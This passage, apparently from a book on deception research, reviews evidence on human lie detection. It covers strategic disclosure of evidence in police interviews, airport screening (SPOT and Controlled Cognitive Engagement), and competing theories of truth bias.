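The 2010 experiments had small samples, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. With 13 judges in each of two groups and a standard deviation of 15 points in individual scores, the difference between the groups' averages would have a margin of error of about 12 points. One experiment of that size could therefore show a large gain or almost none, but a difference of 18 points averaged over several experiments is hard to attribute to chance variation among the judges.

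The choice of senders is a greater concern. Levine expects experiments with few senders to give widely varying results that do not replicate with other small sets of recordings, and this applies equally to his own work. Showing both groups the same recordings removes part of the problem, because an unusually sincere-looking liar would affect both. But it does not establish how often other liars would say something that the available background information exposes. A well-informed judge has much less to test when a liar says only "I didn't do it" than when a liar invents a lecture.

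The most serious weakness is that the experimenters knew who had lied when they supplied the background. Even an honest experimenter will look for information that seems relevant, and knowing the answer makes relevant information easier to recognise. A detective has many facts, most of them useless, and does not know which ones bear on the lie. The average of 75 percent therefore reflects the particular information supplied, not a general level of human ability. More revealing facts would raise it, as the 97 percent in the experiment with the clock shows, and irrelevant ones might not help at all.

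The estimate would be better if one team chose the background before another team revealed which statements were lies, and if a comparison group received equally detailed but irrelevant information. That group would show how much of the gain comes from extra attention. In the 2005 training experiment, a lesson on useless cues raised accuracy by six points, so attention alone could plausibly explain part of an 18-point gain, but probably not all of it.

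Reid's *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010) shows how easily people can misread the experiments. Reid, a firm that trains interrogators, quotes the researchers' conclusion in support of its technique. The technique teaches investigators to look for changes from a person's normal behaviour and for clusters of behavioural signs, always alongside the case evidence. But in the quoted passage, the researchers explain that in all but one study, nonverbal behaviour was the same in both conditions and only the background differed. The improvement is therefore not evidence for reading behavioural signs, and in the experiment by Bond and colleagues, people who saw the behaviour as well as the informative background did worse than people given only the background.

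Much of this evidence comes from one group of collaborators. Blair and Levine worked together on the 2010 experiments, the 2012 recommendations for police and the 2018 paper on correspondence, and Levine describes Blair as a valued co-author and close friend. Such collaboration is normal in science, but researchers who share a theory may also share assumptions about which background knowledge is relevant. The studies by Bond, Reinhard and their respective colleagues are important partly because they came from other groups.

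In *Beyond 50%*, O’Connor, Lyon and colleagues (2024) ran another independent test, this time with children's lies. The children in the videos either told the truth or lied to conceal a misdeed they had taken part in. In the first study, 400 adults watched either a full interview, with or without background information, or only part of the interview with background information. The background described what might have happened and how someone might have coached the child, so the adults still had to decide from each child's account whether it had happened.

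Background information improved overall accuracy and accuracy for lies. It helped most when adults watched children answer recall questions, which invite them to describe events in their own words. This fits the idea that background is useful when the speaker has said enough to compare with it. However, the adults also became too ready to call children liars. In a second study, 100 adults received simpler information about coaching and watched the full interviews. Their accuracy was slightly lower but still well above chance, and they no longer leaned towards disbelief. In the first study, the information about coaching had evidently both helped adults test the children's accounts and led them to expect lies.

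## Questioning suspects while holding back evidence

An interviewer who has evidence can choose when to reveal it, whereas a judge watching a recording can only compare the speaker's words with background information afterwards. In the technique called strategic use of evidence, the interviewer asks about the facts before revealing the evidence, so a guilty suspect has to answer without knowing what evidence they need to explain.

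Questioning alone does little to help detect lies. In *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, Hartwig (2005) had 30 criminal investigators question students who had or had not taken part in a mock drug deal. The investigators averaged almost 22 years of police experience, had a case file and could ask whatever they wanted. They classified 56.7 percent of the students correctly, which was not significantly better than chance, and got the same score when they watched a colleague's interview on video. Levine (2014), in *Active Deception Detection*, also concludes that merely talking to a speaker or asking questions works no better than watching, but that using evidence or encouraging people to be honest can be highly effective.

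### What guilty and innocent suspects expect

Guilty and innocent suspects both want the interviewer to believe them, but only guilty suspects have incriminating facts to hide. According to *Interviewing Suspects in Denial*, the technique depends mainly on what suspects think the interviewer knows, because this affects their strategy and therefore their answers.

A guilty suspect who thinks the police know little will tend to leave incriminating facts out of a free account. A direct question about those facts forces a riskier choice. Admitting being at the scene gives the police new information, while denying it works only if they have no evidence. Hartwig found that guilty suspects usually chose denial.

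Innocent suspects are less likely than guilty ones to plan a strategy. After a mock theft, 37.5 percent of innocent suspects told Hartwig they had prepared one, compared with 60.5 percent of guilty suspects. The guilty suspects described varied strategies, such as giving a consistent story or an alibi. Innocent suspects most often said they had told the truth as it happened. About 83 percent of the innocent suspects expected the interviewer to believe them, often because they thought their innocence showed.

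If the interviewer reveals the evidence at the start, this difference in strategy disappears, because a guilty suspect can then construct an account that fits the evidence, as *Police officers' use of evidence to elicit admissions* warns.

### One fingerprint, step by step

Suppose £300 disappears from a metal cash box in the office of a garden centre. The police find one fingerprint on the lid, and it belongs to a driver who delivered compost that day. The print shows that he touched the box, but not when or why. A detective could use it in four steps:

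1. **List the innocent explanations.** The driver may have pushed the box aside to put down his paperwork, passed it to someone who asked for it, or handled it on an earlier visit. The laboratory may also have matched the wrong person, which the detective has to check separately.
2. **Ask for a free account.** She asks him to describe everything he did at the garden centre, without mentioning the office.
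3. **Cover each explanation with questions.** She asks which rooms he entered, whether he moved anything, whether anyone asked him to fetch something and whether he had been in the office before. She mixes these with questions about the lorry and the staff, so that the box does not stand out.
4. **Reveal the print and compare.** She tells him about the fingerprint, asks him to explain it, and compares his explanation with his earlier answers.

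| Stage | Likely answer if guilty | Likely answer if innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Free account | He unloaded the compost in the yard and left | He unloaded the compost and took the paperwork to the office |
| Questions about the office | He has never been inside | He went in and left the papers on the desk |
| Questions about moving things | He moved nothing indoors | He pushed a metal box aside to make room |
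| After hearing about the print | He now remembers going in and moving a box | He repeats his explanation |

If the detective had started with the print, a guilty driver could have said that he pushed the box aside, as an innocent one would. By the fourth step, the driver has already ruled out that explanation, so using it would mean changing his story. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* calls such changes within-statement inconsistencies and reports that liars show more of them than truth-tellers.

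The detective can also reveal the evidence gradually. *Verbal Lie Detection* describes research in which moving from vague to precise information was the most successful way to separate liars from truth-tellers. In its example, the interviewer first mentions information that the suspect recently visited a station. She later mentions camera footage of him collecting a package there at 7.30 p.m. on a particular date. A liar may change his story at each stage and so give several different versions.

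Even a clear contradiction does not prove theft. The driver may have hidden his visit to the office because he went in to make a private call. But the detective now has a specific point to investigate, which she would not have if she had only noticed that he seemed nervous.

### A three-hour lesson for police trainees

In an experiment published in 2006, Hartwig, Granhag, Strömwall and Kronkvist tested whether police trainees could learn this method. Each of 82 trainees questioned a different mock suspect. The guilty suspects had stolen money from a briefcase in a shop. The innocent ones had visited the same shop and done a task that required them to touch the briefcase. The incriminating evidence in the case file, such as fingerprints, therefore applied to both groups and was not enough to identify the thieves.

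Half of the trainees first had about three hours of training. They learned to find the potentially incriminating facts in a case file, plan questions about them and withhold them until the end. They watched video examples and practised on one another, but learned nothing about cues to deception. The other half questioned suspects however they liked. Hartwig reports the results:

| Trainees | Accuracy for truths | Accuracy for lies | Overall accuracy |
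|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 85% | 86% | 85.4% |
| Untrained | 57% | 55% | 56.1% |

Both groups had the case file, so the trained group's advantage did not come from knowing more facts. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them, but innocent suspects did not. Trained interviewers were also more likely to call a suspect a liar the more that suspect contradicted the evidence, while the untrained group's verdicts were not significantly linked to contradictions.

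The experiment had no placebo lesson, so closer attention may explain some of the 29-point gain, though probably not most of it. The small sample creates more uncertainty. Trained interviewers were right about 35 of 41 suspects, which is consistent with a true accuracy between about 72 and 93 percent.

If only one suspect in ten were lying, about 39 percent of the trained group's accusations would be correct. Police usually question people they already have some reason to suspect, so the proportion of liars may be higher. Nobody can estimate that proportion from the experiment, because half the suspects were guilty by design.

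In an earlier experiment, Hartwig and colleagues varied only when the interviewer revealed the evidence. Students who watched the interviews judged correctly 42.2 percent of the time when the evidence came at the start and 60.9 percent when it came at the end. Part of that gap comes from the early group's unusually low score, and late disclosure beat guessing by only about 11 points. It also helped mainly with lies, which students identified 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 53.8 percent for truths. Hartwig suggests that the students treated contradictions with the evidence as a sign of lying but did not treat agreement with it as a sign of honesty.

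Hartwig calls agreement between statement and evidence an "objective cue to deception". Under Levine's narrower definition of a cue, assessing that agreement is a judgment of content. Supporters of both approaches can therefore claim the result, as they can with plausibility.

### Later experiments and police practice

In *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, Brennen and Magnussen (2022) consider holding back evidence the most promising method that relies on human judgment. They list effect sizes of 1.06 from a 2014 meta-analysis and 1.72 from a later one, but don't state exactly what each figure compares. If both measure how much more often guilty suspects contradict the evidence than innocent ones do, judging by contradictions alone would be at most about 70 percent accurate based on the first figure and 81 percent based on the second.

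In the later meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects*, Oleszkiewicz and Watson (2021) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more than innocent suspects did. Guilty suspects also contradicted it more when interviewers revealed it late or gradually instead of early. But there were signs that small studies had influenced the results, and Oleszkiewicz and Watson urge considerable caution about the size of some effects. The process that Luke described for cues could also make this technique look more effective than it is.

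A newer experiment also found an effect of timing. In *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength*, Polman, Luther and colleagues (2024) interviewed 101 people by video link, all playing a suspect guilty of theft. Late disclosure led them to contradict both the evidence and themselves more often, but it did not affect rapport or yield more new information for the investigation. Because there were no innocent suspects, the experiment cannot show how often honest people would have made similar mistakes. This leaves open how useful late disclosure is for identifying liars.

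In practice, interviewers have often presented the evidence first. They typically did so in the 182 American interrogations that Richard Leo analysed in 1996, and some police manuals recommend it. This may persuade a suspect that denial is pointless, but a liar also learns what to explain.

Field research has so far shown more about interviewers' behaviour than about their accuracy, because researchers seldom know for certain whether a real suspect is lying. *Proximity-Based Evidence Disclosure* (Madfors, Oleszkiewicz and Jones, 2023) reports that interviewers followed training in a related method, and attributes this partly to the training giving them a practical purpose for disclosing evidence. It adds that such training can make interviewers more willing to seek clarification of the evidence. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* (2025) recommends teaching officers to adapt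 when they disclose evidence to the interview instead of following a fixed protocol, because real interviews are less predictable than experiments.

Digital evidence needs the same preparation as the fingerprint. In *A Ronin Without a Master*, a study of police in England and Wales, officers say they first establish that the suspect was responsible for the activity on a device. If an interviewer reveals a phone's location before asking who had the phone, a guilty suspect can say he lent it to someone.

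### Questions with different answers for liars and truth-tellers

An interviewer without physical evidence can still ask questions that honest and dishonest people tend to answer differently. "Did you look at the answers?" is a poor question for the quiz student, because an honest student and a lying cheat will both say no. It is better to ask how the student knew a particular answer. An honest student may be able to name a book or a lesson, while a cheat has to invent a source that the interviewer might check.

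*Diagnostic Utility* (Levine, Blair and Clare, 2014) tested different sets of questions in six experiments. In the first three, both students and experienced judges were more than 70 percent accurate when the questions were well chosen. In the next two, the questions misled federal investigators but not students. The last experiment compared judges with different levels of experience across three sets of questions, and accuracy ranged from 32 to 73 percent.

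The judges who scored 32 percent would have done better by reversing every verdict. One possible cause, according to Social Science Space, is that a badly designed question can make an honest person nervous and uncertain, which observers may mistake for deception. Questions can therefore do as much harm as good, and the experiments support testing them beforehand rather than questioning people more.

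### Experts who were almost always right

Interviewers who were free to seek a confession achieved the highest accuracies. Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014) report in *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* that one expert correctly classified all 33 students interviewed about cheating in a quiz. In a second experiment, five other experts conducted 89 interviews and were 97.8 percent accurate about whether cheating had occurred.

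According to *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014), each student took the quiz with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers, and both had a chance to look at the answers. The first expert, who trained police and soldiers in interrogation, asked the students how they knew their correct answers, how someone might cheat and what their partner would say. The expert also threatened an investigation if a student had cheated to sabotage the study, but said that cheating for money would not be so bad. The interviews lasted about four minutes.

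All four cheats in the first experiment confessed, and so did those involved in 34 of the 40 cases of cheating in the second. There were no false confessions. The confessions explain most of the accuracy. Someone who believed every confession and assumed everyone else was honest would have been right about all 33 students in the first experiment and 83 of the 89 (93.3 percent) in the second. The five experts were right about 87, only four more.

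The same applies to the students who later watched the recordings. Those who saw a sample of interviews from the second experiment were 93.6 percent accurate, almost the same as the simple rule. For the first experiment, Levine and colleagues report 79.1 percent, but Jarrett reports 92.7. Only 4 of the original 33 students had cheated, so if viewers saw the same proportion of cheaters, they would have scored 88 percent by calling everyone honest.

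Vrij, Meissner and Kassin (2015), in *Problems in expert deception detection and the risk of false confessions*, criticised the experiments. In *Accurate expert deception detection*, Levine and Blair (2018) say the main criticism was that the task was so easy that anyone could have done it perfectly. Levine and Blair reply that interviewers outside the laboratory can often use informative answers and ask for confessions too.

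Levine and Blair are right that obtaining an honest confession is a legitimate way to discover a lie, and people often report discovering lies this way in everyday life. But the experiments did not compare the experts with untrained interviewers, so they cannot show how much expertise contributed. They are also a poor test of how well experts can judge someone who keeps denying cheating, because so few of the cheats kept denying it.

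The risk of false confessions is harder to dismiss. None of the 78 interviews in which nobody had cheated produced a false confession, but a false-confession rate of 3 percent could still give that result in so small a sample. A student accused of cheating in a quiz also faces far less pressure than a murder suspect questioned for hours. Kassin et al. (2025) recommend limits on interrogation tactics that imply leniency by playing down an offence, and the remark that cheating for money would not be so bad comes close to such a tactic.

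### Testing for recognition

The concealed information test also depends on facts that investigators have kept from the suspect, but it does not require the suspect to tell a story. Suppose a burglar took a watch. The examiner shows the suspect pictures of a watch, a ring, a camera, a necklace and a phone, while sensors record bodily responses such as sweating. The burglar should respond most strongly to the watch because he recognises it. To an innocent person who has heard nothing about the burglary, all five objects should seem equally plausible.

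The response is a form of orienting, the automatic reaction to something new or personally significant, so Vrij (2008) uses the heading "The Orienting Reflex Approach" in *Detecting Lies and Deceit*. Cue theorists expect lying to change a person's state. An examiner using this test also measures the body, but expects recognition to cause the change, even if the suspect says nothing.

Asking several questions makes an accidental match unlikely. If an innocent person is equally likely to respond most strongly to any of five options, the chance that the strongest response is to the correct one is one in five. With six independent questions, the chance of four or more such matches is about 1.7 percent.

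That calculation fails if the suspect learned the details from a newspaper, a witness or an earlier interview. Recognition also does not prove guilt, since someone who bought the stolen watch would recognise it too. The burglar, meanwhile, may not recognise details he never noticed, such as the colour of the carpet.

### Wrong evidence, bad memories and prepared suspects

Withholding evidence works only when the interviewer has evidence about something that an innocent person would probably mention. The supervisor of the employee who arrived late could ask for a full account of the journey before mentioning the railway's records, but without records she would have nothing to compare with the account. Hartwig acknowledges that the experiments used simple crimes, only a few pieces of evidence and student suspects, and did not test whether the effects of training lasted.

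The evidence must also be correct. If the fingerprint belongs to someone else, an innocent driver who truthfully says he never entered the office will appear to contradict it. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* examined how police interviewers reacted when a suspect told them that a witness statement they had just disclosed was wrong. Of 50 interviewers, 11 actively followed up the correction, 35 responded neutrally and four dismissed it. An interviewer who dismisses such a correction may mistake a true statement for a lie.

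Withholding true evidence is different from inventing evidence. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* cites research that links fabricated evidence to false confessions by innocent people and fewer confessions by guilty ones. A guilty suspect often knows what evidence could exist and may recognise a bluff.

Innocent people can contradict accurate evidence too. A driver who visits twelve shops a day may forget moving a box, and another may deny entering the office because he fears that admitting it will make him a suspect. Brennen and Magnussen therefore treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of guilt. The detective could ask the first driver to go through his delivery notes, or check whether he has made similar mistakes about visits where nothing went missing.

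Suspects who know the method can adapt. *Managing disclosure outcomes in intelligence interviews* describes an experiment by Luke and colleagues in which mock suspects learned that the interviewer might have incriminating camera footage. Guilty suspects tended either to deny everything or to give a lot of accurate information about their movements without admitting guilt. *What to reveal and what to conceal* (2021) similarly found that guilty suspects decided what to reveal based on how much the information would harm them.

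A well-prepared thief at the garden centre could therefore account for the fingerprint by volunteering that he entered the office and moved the cash box, and deny only taking the money. To catch him, the detective would need evidence he had not anticipated, such as a record of a cash deposit that evening, and would have to ask about his finances before revealing it. He could also refuse to answer, leaving her with no statement to compare with the fingerprint.

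## Screening airport passengers by behaviour or by questions

Airport screeners rarely have evidence they could withhold during questioning. Almost all passengers are harmless, and screeners know little about any of them and have only a few minutes to decide who needs a closer look. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) spent years training officers to make that decision from passengers' behaviour. In Europe, two British psychologists trained security agents to ask passengers about their lives instead, and tested the method at working airports.

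### How SPOT turned behaviour into points

The TSA began testing Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) in 2003. By fiscal year 2012, the agency had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports and had spent about $900 million on the programme since 2007. These figures come from *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

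Officers learned to recognise 94 signs related to stress, fear or deception. The TSA keeps most details of the list secret, but GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) gives two examples from a later version: how a person swallows and how wide open their eyes are.

Officers worked in pairs, watching the queue and exchanging a few words with passengers. According to the TSA, they needed less than 30 seconds to observe an average passenger. They compared each person's behaviour with what was normal at that checkpoint and added points for each sign they saw. Anyone whose score reached a threshold went to referral screening, which took 13 minutes on average. There, the officers searched the passenger and their bags, checked their travel documents and chatted with them while looking for more signs. If the score passed a higher threshold, or the officers found something such as a forged document, they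 called the police.

A points system works only if officers award points in the same way. GAO interviewed 25 officers, and 21 said that officers could interpret certain behaviours differently. Among 2,199 officers, referral rates ranged from zero to 26 per 160 hours worked, and at least 76 officers took part in no referrals over two years. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than anything else GAO examined. TSA officials suggested that airports have different kinds of passengers, which may be part of the reason. But TSA had not yet measured whether two officers watching the same person would agree.

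### What the validation study measured

In 2011, the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the TSA, published a study of whether SPOT worked. Attackers are too rare to count, so the study instead classed passengers as high-risk if they had fraudulent documents or serious prohibited or illegal items, or if the police arrested them.

GAO found several problems with one part of the study, which compared 23,265 passengers whom officers had selected using SPOT with 71,589 selected at random at the same 43 airports. SPOT was reportedly between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome. Such a result would be impressive for any method of reading behaviour, because most nonverbal cues are weak on average.

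The points system favoured SPOT. Suppose officers refer a passenger at 5 points and call the police at 8 (the real thresholds are secret). A passenger referred for suspicious behaviour already has at least 5 points and needs at most 3 more, while a randomly selected passenger starts with few or none and may need all 8. The police will therefore see a much larger share of the SPOT passengers, and will arrest a larger share of them even if both groups contain the same proportion of wanted people.

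Every randomly selected passenger whom the police arrested had fraudulent documents or serious prohibited or illegal items, whereas most of the SPOT arrests were for other reasons, including outstanding warrants, public intoxication and disorderly conduct. An officer can recognise from a passenger's behaviour that they are drunk without detecting a lie.

The points problem affects fraudulent documents less, because officers checked for them directly in both groups. But the officers knew which passengers they had picked at random, and may have searched those passengers less carefully. The timing also differed, with 61 percent of random selections made between July and September, compared with 33 percent of SPOT selections. SPOT may have been better than random selection at finding fraudulent documents, but the study can't show by how much.

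Another part of the study analysed 247,630 SPOT referrals and found that 14 of 41 behavioural indicators were significantly related to at least one of the high-risk outcomes. Chance alone would probably produce fewer than 14. However, the database had room for only eight behaviours per passenger, and GAO had already judged the database's records too unreliable for this kind of analysis. The records also covered only people officers had found suspicious enough to refer, so they could not show how often harmless passengers displayed the same signs. GAO concluded that the results did not establish whether the indicators worked.

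Even a sound result would have been about substitutes for terrorists rather than terrorists themselves. According to Skift, SPOT referrals led to 1,083 arrests in the programme's first four and a half years, none of them on terrorism charges. There may have been no terrorists to find, but without such arrests the TSA had to assume that an attacker behaves like a drug smuggler or a person with an outstanding warrant. A 2008 report for the Department of Defense, which GAO cites, rejected that assumption.

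GAO also describes a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country. Passengers officers selected for their behaviour were more likely to face further questioning than passengers selected at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers selected for behaviour with others who had similar physical characteristics. The researchers attributed the original difference more to profiling than to behaviour.

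### What became of the programme

In 2013, GAO recommended that the TSA limit funding for behaviour detection until it had scientific evidence that the indicators worked. The Department of Homeland Security disagreed, but the TSA later cut spending and shortened its list to 36 indicators, citing 178 sources to support them. GAO found that 137 of these sources were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Only three sources provided valid evidence for the indicators they were cited to support, and 28 of the 36 indicators had no valid evidence.

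By early fiscal year 2018, the TSA had ended the stand-alone programme and abolished the post of behaviour detection officer. However, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) reports that screeners trained in behaviour detection were still using it, largely to support dog teams.

*Aviation security by consent using the Controlled Cognitive Engagement (CCE) alternative screening* (Dando and Ormerod, 2020) describes a different check, an interview that American rules then required for everyone flying to the United States from abroad on an American airline. Screeners asked every passenger the same questions, mostly about their luggage, and watched for signs such as agitation, sweating or unsuitable clothes. Frequent flyers sometimes answered before the screener had finished asking.

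### Asking what a genuine traveller should know

Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando, a former London police officer, designed an alternative called Controlled Cognitive Engagement. Ormerod and Dando's slides on the method, *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2015), divide it into three stages:

1. **Establish a baseline.** The agent starts a friendly conversation and notices how the passenger normally talks.
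2. **Ask for an account.** The agent asks an open question that the passenger is unlikely to have prepared for, such as a request to describe the relatives they are visiting. The answer commits the passenger to a version of the facts.
3. **Test the account.** The agent asks about something that a person with that background should know, and watches for a change in how the passenger responds.

The agent repeats this on other topics. After three rounds, which take about three minutes in total, the agent lets the passenger through or flags them for further screening.

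Suppose a passenger says she is flying to Chicago for a fencing competition. When the agent asks how she took up fencing, she says she joined a club while studying at Oxford. The agent then asks how she used to get from the railway station to the university, a question Bower suggests in *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers*. A real graduate might say she usually walked but took the bus when it rained. An impostor who has spent a week learning about fencing may say only that it depended on the day, and be just as vague about where she lived.

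The agent doesn't need to know how to get from the station to the university. *New airport security screening method more than 20 times as successful* (2014), a press release from the American Psychological Association, explains that agents looked for shorter and more evasive answers. The method therefore uses both approaches to catching lies. An agent needs background knowledge to work out what a real Oxford graduate would know, but judges the answer partly by a cue, its length.

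The questioning method also uses a better baseline than SPOT did. The agent compares a passenger with how the same person was talking a minute earlier. SPOT officers compared the passenger with other people at the checkpoint, so a habitually nervous traveller would stand out.

### The airport trial

Ormerod and Dando (2015), in *Finding a needle in a haystack*, tested the method in an eight-month trial at eight European airports, mainly Heathrow. They randomly assigned 79 of 162 security agents to a week of classroom training and a week of training on the job. All but two passed. The other 83 agents had no extra training and continued to use the scripted interview and look for suspicious signs.

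The researchers also recruited 204 mock passengers, including drama students and undercover detectives. Each had a false background and a week to research it. One had to pose as a telecommunications engineer on his way to an amateur fencing competition. Mock passengers received £60, and another £60 if they got past the agents. They carried realistic tickets and joined the normal queues, at a rate of about one for every 1,000 genuine passengers. The agents did not know which passengers were fake.

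The table compares the two methods. The last three rows come from recordings of 120 genuine passengers at Heathrow, which Dando and Ormerod analysed separately.

| | Questioning method | Suspicious signs |
|---|---|---|
| Mock passengers caught | 66% | 3–5% |
| Genuine passengers flagged | under 1% | under 1% |
| Questions per interview | 10 | 27 |
| Words spoken by the passenger | 203 | 26 |
| Pieces of information revealed | 18 | 1 |

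The press release on the trial gives a detection rate of 3 percent for suspicious signs, while the trial paper gives "less than 5%". Bower reports that agents looking for suspicious signs stopped only ten mock passengers. Detection with the questioning method rose from just over 60 percent in the first month to more than 70 percent in the sixth, by which time detection with suspicious signs had fallen to zero.

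The low false-alarm rate makes the 66 percent detection rate more impressive, because an agent could catch every liar by flagging everybody. Agents looking for suspicious signs caught few liars partly because they flagged hardly anyone. If they flagged 3 percent of mock passengers and 0.5 percent of genuine ones, they did better than random selection.

The measure d′ makes the comparison fairer because it allows for differences in how readily people suspect others. If the false-alarm rate were 0.5 percent, d′ would be about 0.7 for suspicious signs and 3.0 for the questioning method. The average in Bond and DePaulo's collection was 0.24. A d′ of 3.0 would allow about 93 percent accuracy if half the passengers were lying, but with one mock passenger per 1,000, agents would still flag about five genuine passengers for every mock passenger they screened. Nobody knows how many of the genuine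 passengers whom agents flagged were lying about something.

### What made the difference

A d′ of 3.0 is so far above the usual results that the task itself probably made the lies easier to detect. In the standard experiment, a sender may tell one small lie about a holiday. The mock passengers had to maintain a whole false identity under questioning after only a week's preparation, while genuine passengers only had to talk about themselves.

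Only one of the two groups of agents was trained, and the training covered rapport and myths about lying as well as the new questions. Greater attention or enthusiasm among the trained agents may have contributed, as with placebo training, but is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

The amount of conversation is a more serious alternative explanation. Genuine passengers spoke about eight times as many words with the questioning method, although the interviews were not significantly longer. Passengers had more chance to speak because agents using this method spoke almost 75 percent less than the others (Dando, 2014). Mock passengers said less and less as the questions continued, which agents might have noticed in any open conversation, without testing what the passenger knew. The trial therefore shows that the whole method worked much better than the scripted interview, but not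 how much the knowledge questions added.

The trial used the airlines' scripted interview as its comparison and did not test SPOT, although much of the publicity presented the trial as a verdict on American screening. SPOT officers watched people in a queue, scored them on a long list of signs and could search anyone who reached the threshold.

Mark Frank, a psychologist at the University at Buffalo, told Bower that the audio recordings cannot show whether the mock passengers gave nonverbal signs that agents missed. The passengers may have given none, because they faced no danger of arrest or worse. This is a reasonable objection to treating the 3 percent as proof that behaviour reveals nothing about real attackers.

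The same difference could also make the questioning method look more effective than it is. A real attacker can travel under his own name, describe his job and home town truthfully, and lie only about the purpose of his trip. He could answer the question about the railway station as easily as any other passenger. An agent would have to ask about the lie itself, such as the friend he claims to be visiting, and he may have prepared that part for months.

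### Use and replication

In Inside Science's *New Airport Screening Method Catches More Than 20 Times As Many Liars* (2014), Levine called the results "jaw-dropping" if taken at face value and recommended that airports adopt the method immediately while monitoring how well it worked. Judee Burgoon, who helped develop interpersonal deception theory, wanted more validation first and thought automated detection of nonverbal cues might improve the method. Trained agents at two major European airports were still using the method at the time.

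Ormerod and Dando report that agents had used the method on more than three million passengers by May 2015. This shows that the method is practical at a busy airport, but not what share of liars it catches, because nobody knows how many got through.

Passengers did not seem to mind the extra questions. In Dando and Ormerod's survey of 120 people at Heathrow, passengers rated the questioning method 4.5 out of 5 for enjoyment, compared with 3.1 for the scripted interview, and found it no less acceptable. A few disliked the personal questions, and one was not sure the conversation had been a security check.

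The survey took place during the original trial, so it does not replicate the 66 percent detection rate. Independent replication is especially important because Ormerod and Dando market the method through a company. Another team could add a third group of agents who hold the same friendly conversation without the knowledge questions, and some mock passengers who use their real identities and lie only about why they are travelling.

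## When background knowledge misleads the judge

People who know a situation well usually have some idea of how many people in it will lie, and that idea can be wrong. In *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015) tested how much such an expectation sways judgments of individual statements. They invented a trivia game in which players could cheat while the experimenter was out of the room, and described it to 80 people. Every player denied cheating, so the cheats were lying. Inventing the game and its players let the researchers decide how informative each cue would be.

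Participants first learned about four cues, such as a higher-pitched voice and mid-sentence pauses. For each cue, they judged 40 players who had shown it and found out each time whether they were right. Depending on the cue, these players had told the truth between 20 and 80 percent of the time. A cue at 20 percent was a good sign of lying, one at 80 percent was a good sign of honesty, and one at 50 percent was useless.

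The researchers then told some participants that the game was so hard that most players must have cheated. They told the others that it was easy and that most players had no need to cheat. Everyone judged 80 more players, this time without feedback. When the cue was useless, people who thought the game was easy called 67 percent of the denials true, compared with 41 percent for those who thought it was hard. The gap shrank as the cues became more informative in either direction.

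Someone who combined the two kinds of information correctly would show the same pattern. Suppose a player is 60 percent likely to be honest if the game was easy and 40 percent if it was hard, a gap of 20 points. If the player also shows a cue that accompanies the truth 80 percent of the time, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, raises these figures to 86 and 73 percent, narrowing the gap to 13 points. Street and colleagues compared a formula of this kind with a rule that uses either the cue or the expectation, whichever is more informative. The combined formula did slightly better, but neither predicted new participants' judgments well.

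The experiment made the cues unrealistically clear, because participants read them on a screen and had just learned how reliable they were. Every group also heard something about how common cheating was, so the experiment does not show what people would have assumed without that information.

### A sensible guess or a default

The experiment tested the adaptive lie detector account, which Street (2015) proposed in *ALIED* to explain truth bias. Street distinguishes information about a particular statement, such as how many details it contains or a confession that it was false, from information that applies to many statements, such as "salespeople often lie to me" or "Wayne rarely lies". People rely more on the general information when the information about the particular statement is weak. Because most people are honest most of the time, believing a stranger is then a sensible guess. Where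 most people lie, the same reasoning produces a bias towards disbelief.

A sensible guess can still be wrong, and Street does not claim otherwise. Truth bias shrank when judges could answer "unsure" instead of having to choose, which is one piece of evidence that it involves guessing.

According to truth-default theory, by contrast, people do not weigh the chances of a lie until something makes them suspicious. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, Levine points out that most readers will not wonder whether he really wrote the book he is describing until he raises the question.

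In their joint comparison, Levine and Street agree that their theories make many of the same predictions about behaviour. Both theories treat believing others as useful, Street's because people make good use of the information they have, and Levine's because the benefits of efficient communication outweigh the harm of missing some lies. The theories differ most clearly over how people reach a verdict. In Street's adaptive account, people weigh information in the same way whether they end up believing or disbelieving, whereas in Levine's truth-default theory only disbelief needs a trigger.

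Measures of effort could help to separate Levine's theory from the adaptive account. If belief is the default, disbelief might take more time or thought, though Street admits that it is unclear whether Levine's theory requires this. On the adaptive account, the easier verdict is whichever fits the judge's expectations. Street cites an experiment by Millar and Millar in which suspicious people called about as many statements lies with an extra mental task as without one. *The Source of the Truth Bias* reports three experiments in which a decline in the bias was unrelated to how much time judges had to process the statement. Both results count against the idea that doubt always takes extra effort.

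The theories also differ over what happens when lies are common. Suppose judges cannot tell lies from truths but call 67 percent of statements true. They will be right about 60 percent of the time if one statement in five is a lie, and about 40 percent of the time if four in five are. Judges who call only 41 percent true will be right about 45 percent of the time in the first case and 55 percent in the second. Street predicts that people who expect lies will become more accurate as lies become more common, while a fixed tendency to believe would make accuracy fall.

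Levine says that none of his experiments has ever produced a bias towards disbelief, even when he made judges highly suspicious. In Street's experiment, the people who thought the trivia game was hard did show one. But a supporter of truth-default theory can reply that hearing about widespread cheating is itself a trigger. Street objects that the theory's list of triggers is open-ended, so anything that leads to disbelief can count as one. A better test would put people in a setting where they know lies are common, ask them nothing about honesty, and find out whether they think about honesty anyway. Street's experiment could not do this because it asked people to judge every player's honesty.

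### How much an accusation should change a belief

An expectation matters most when the evidence is weak. Bayes' rule shows how much, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of a lie after an accusation = odds beforehand × (share of lies called lies ÷ share of truths called lies)

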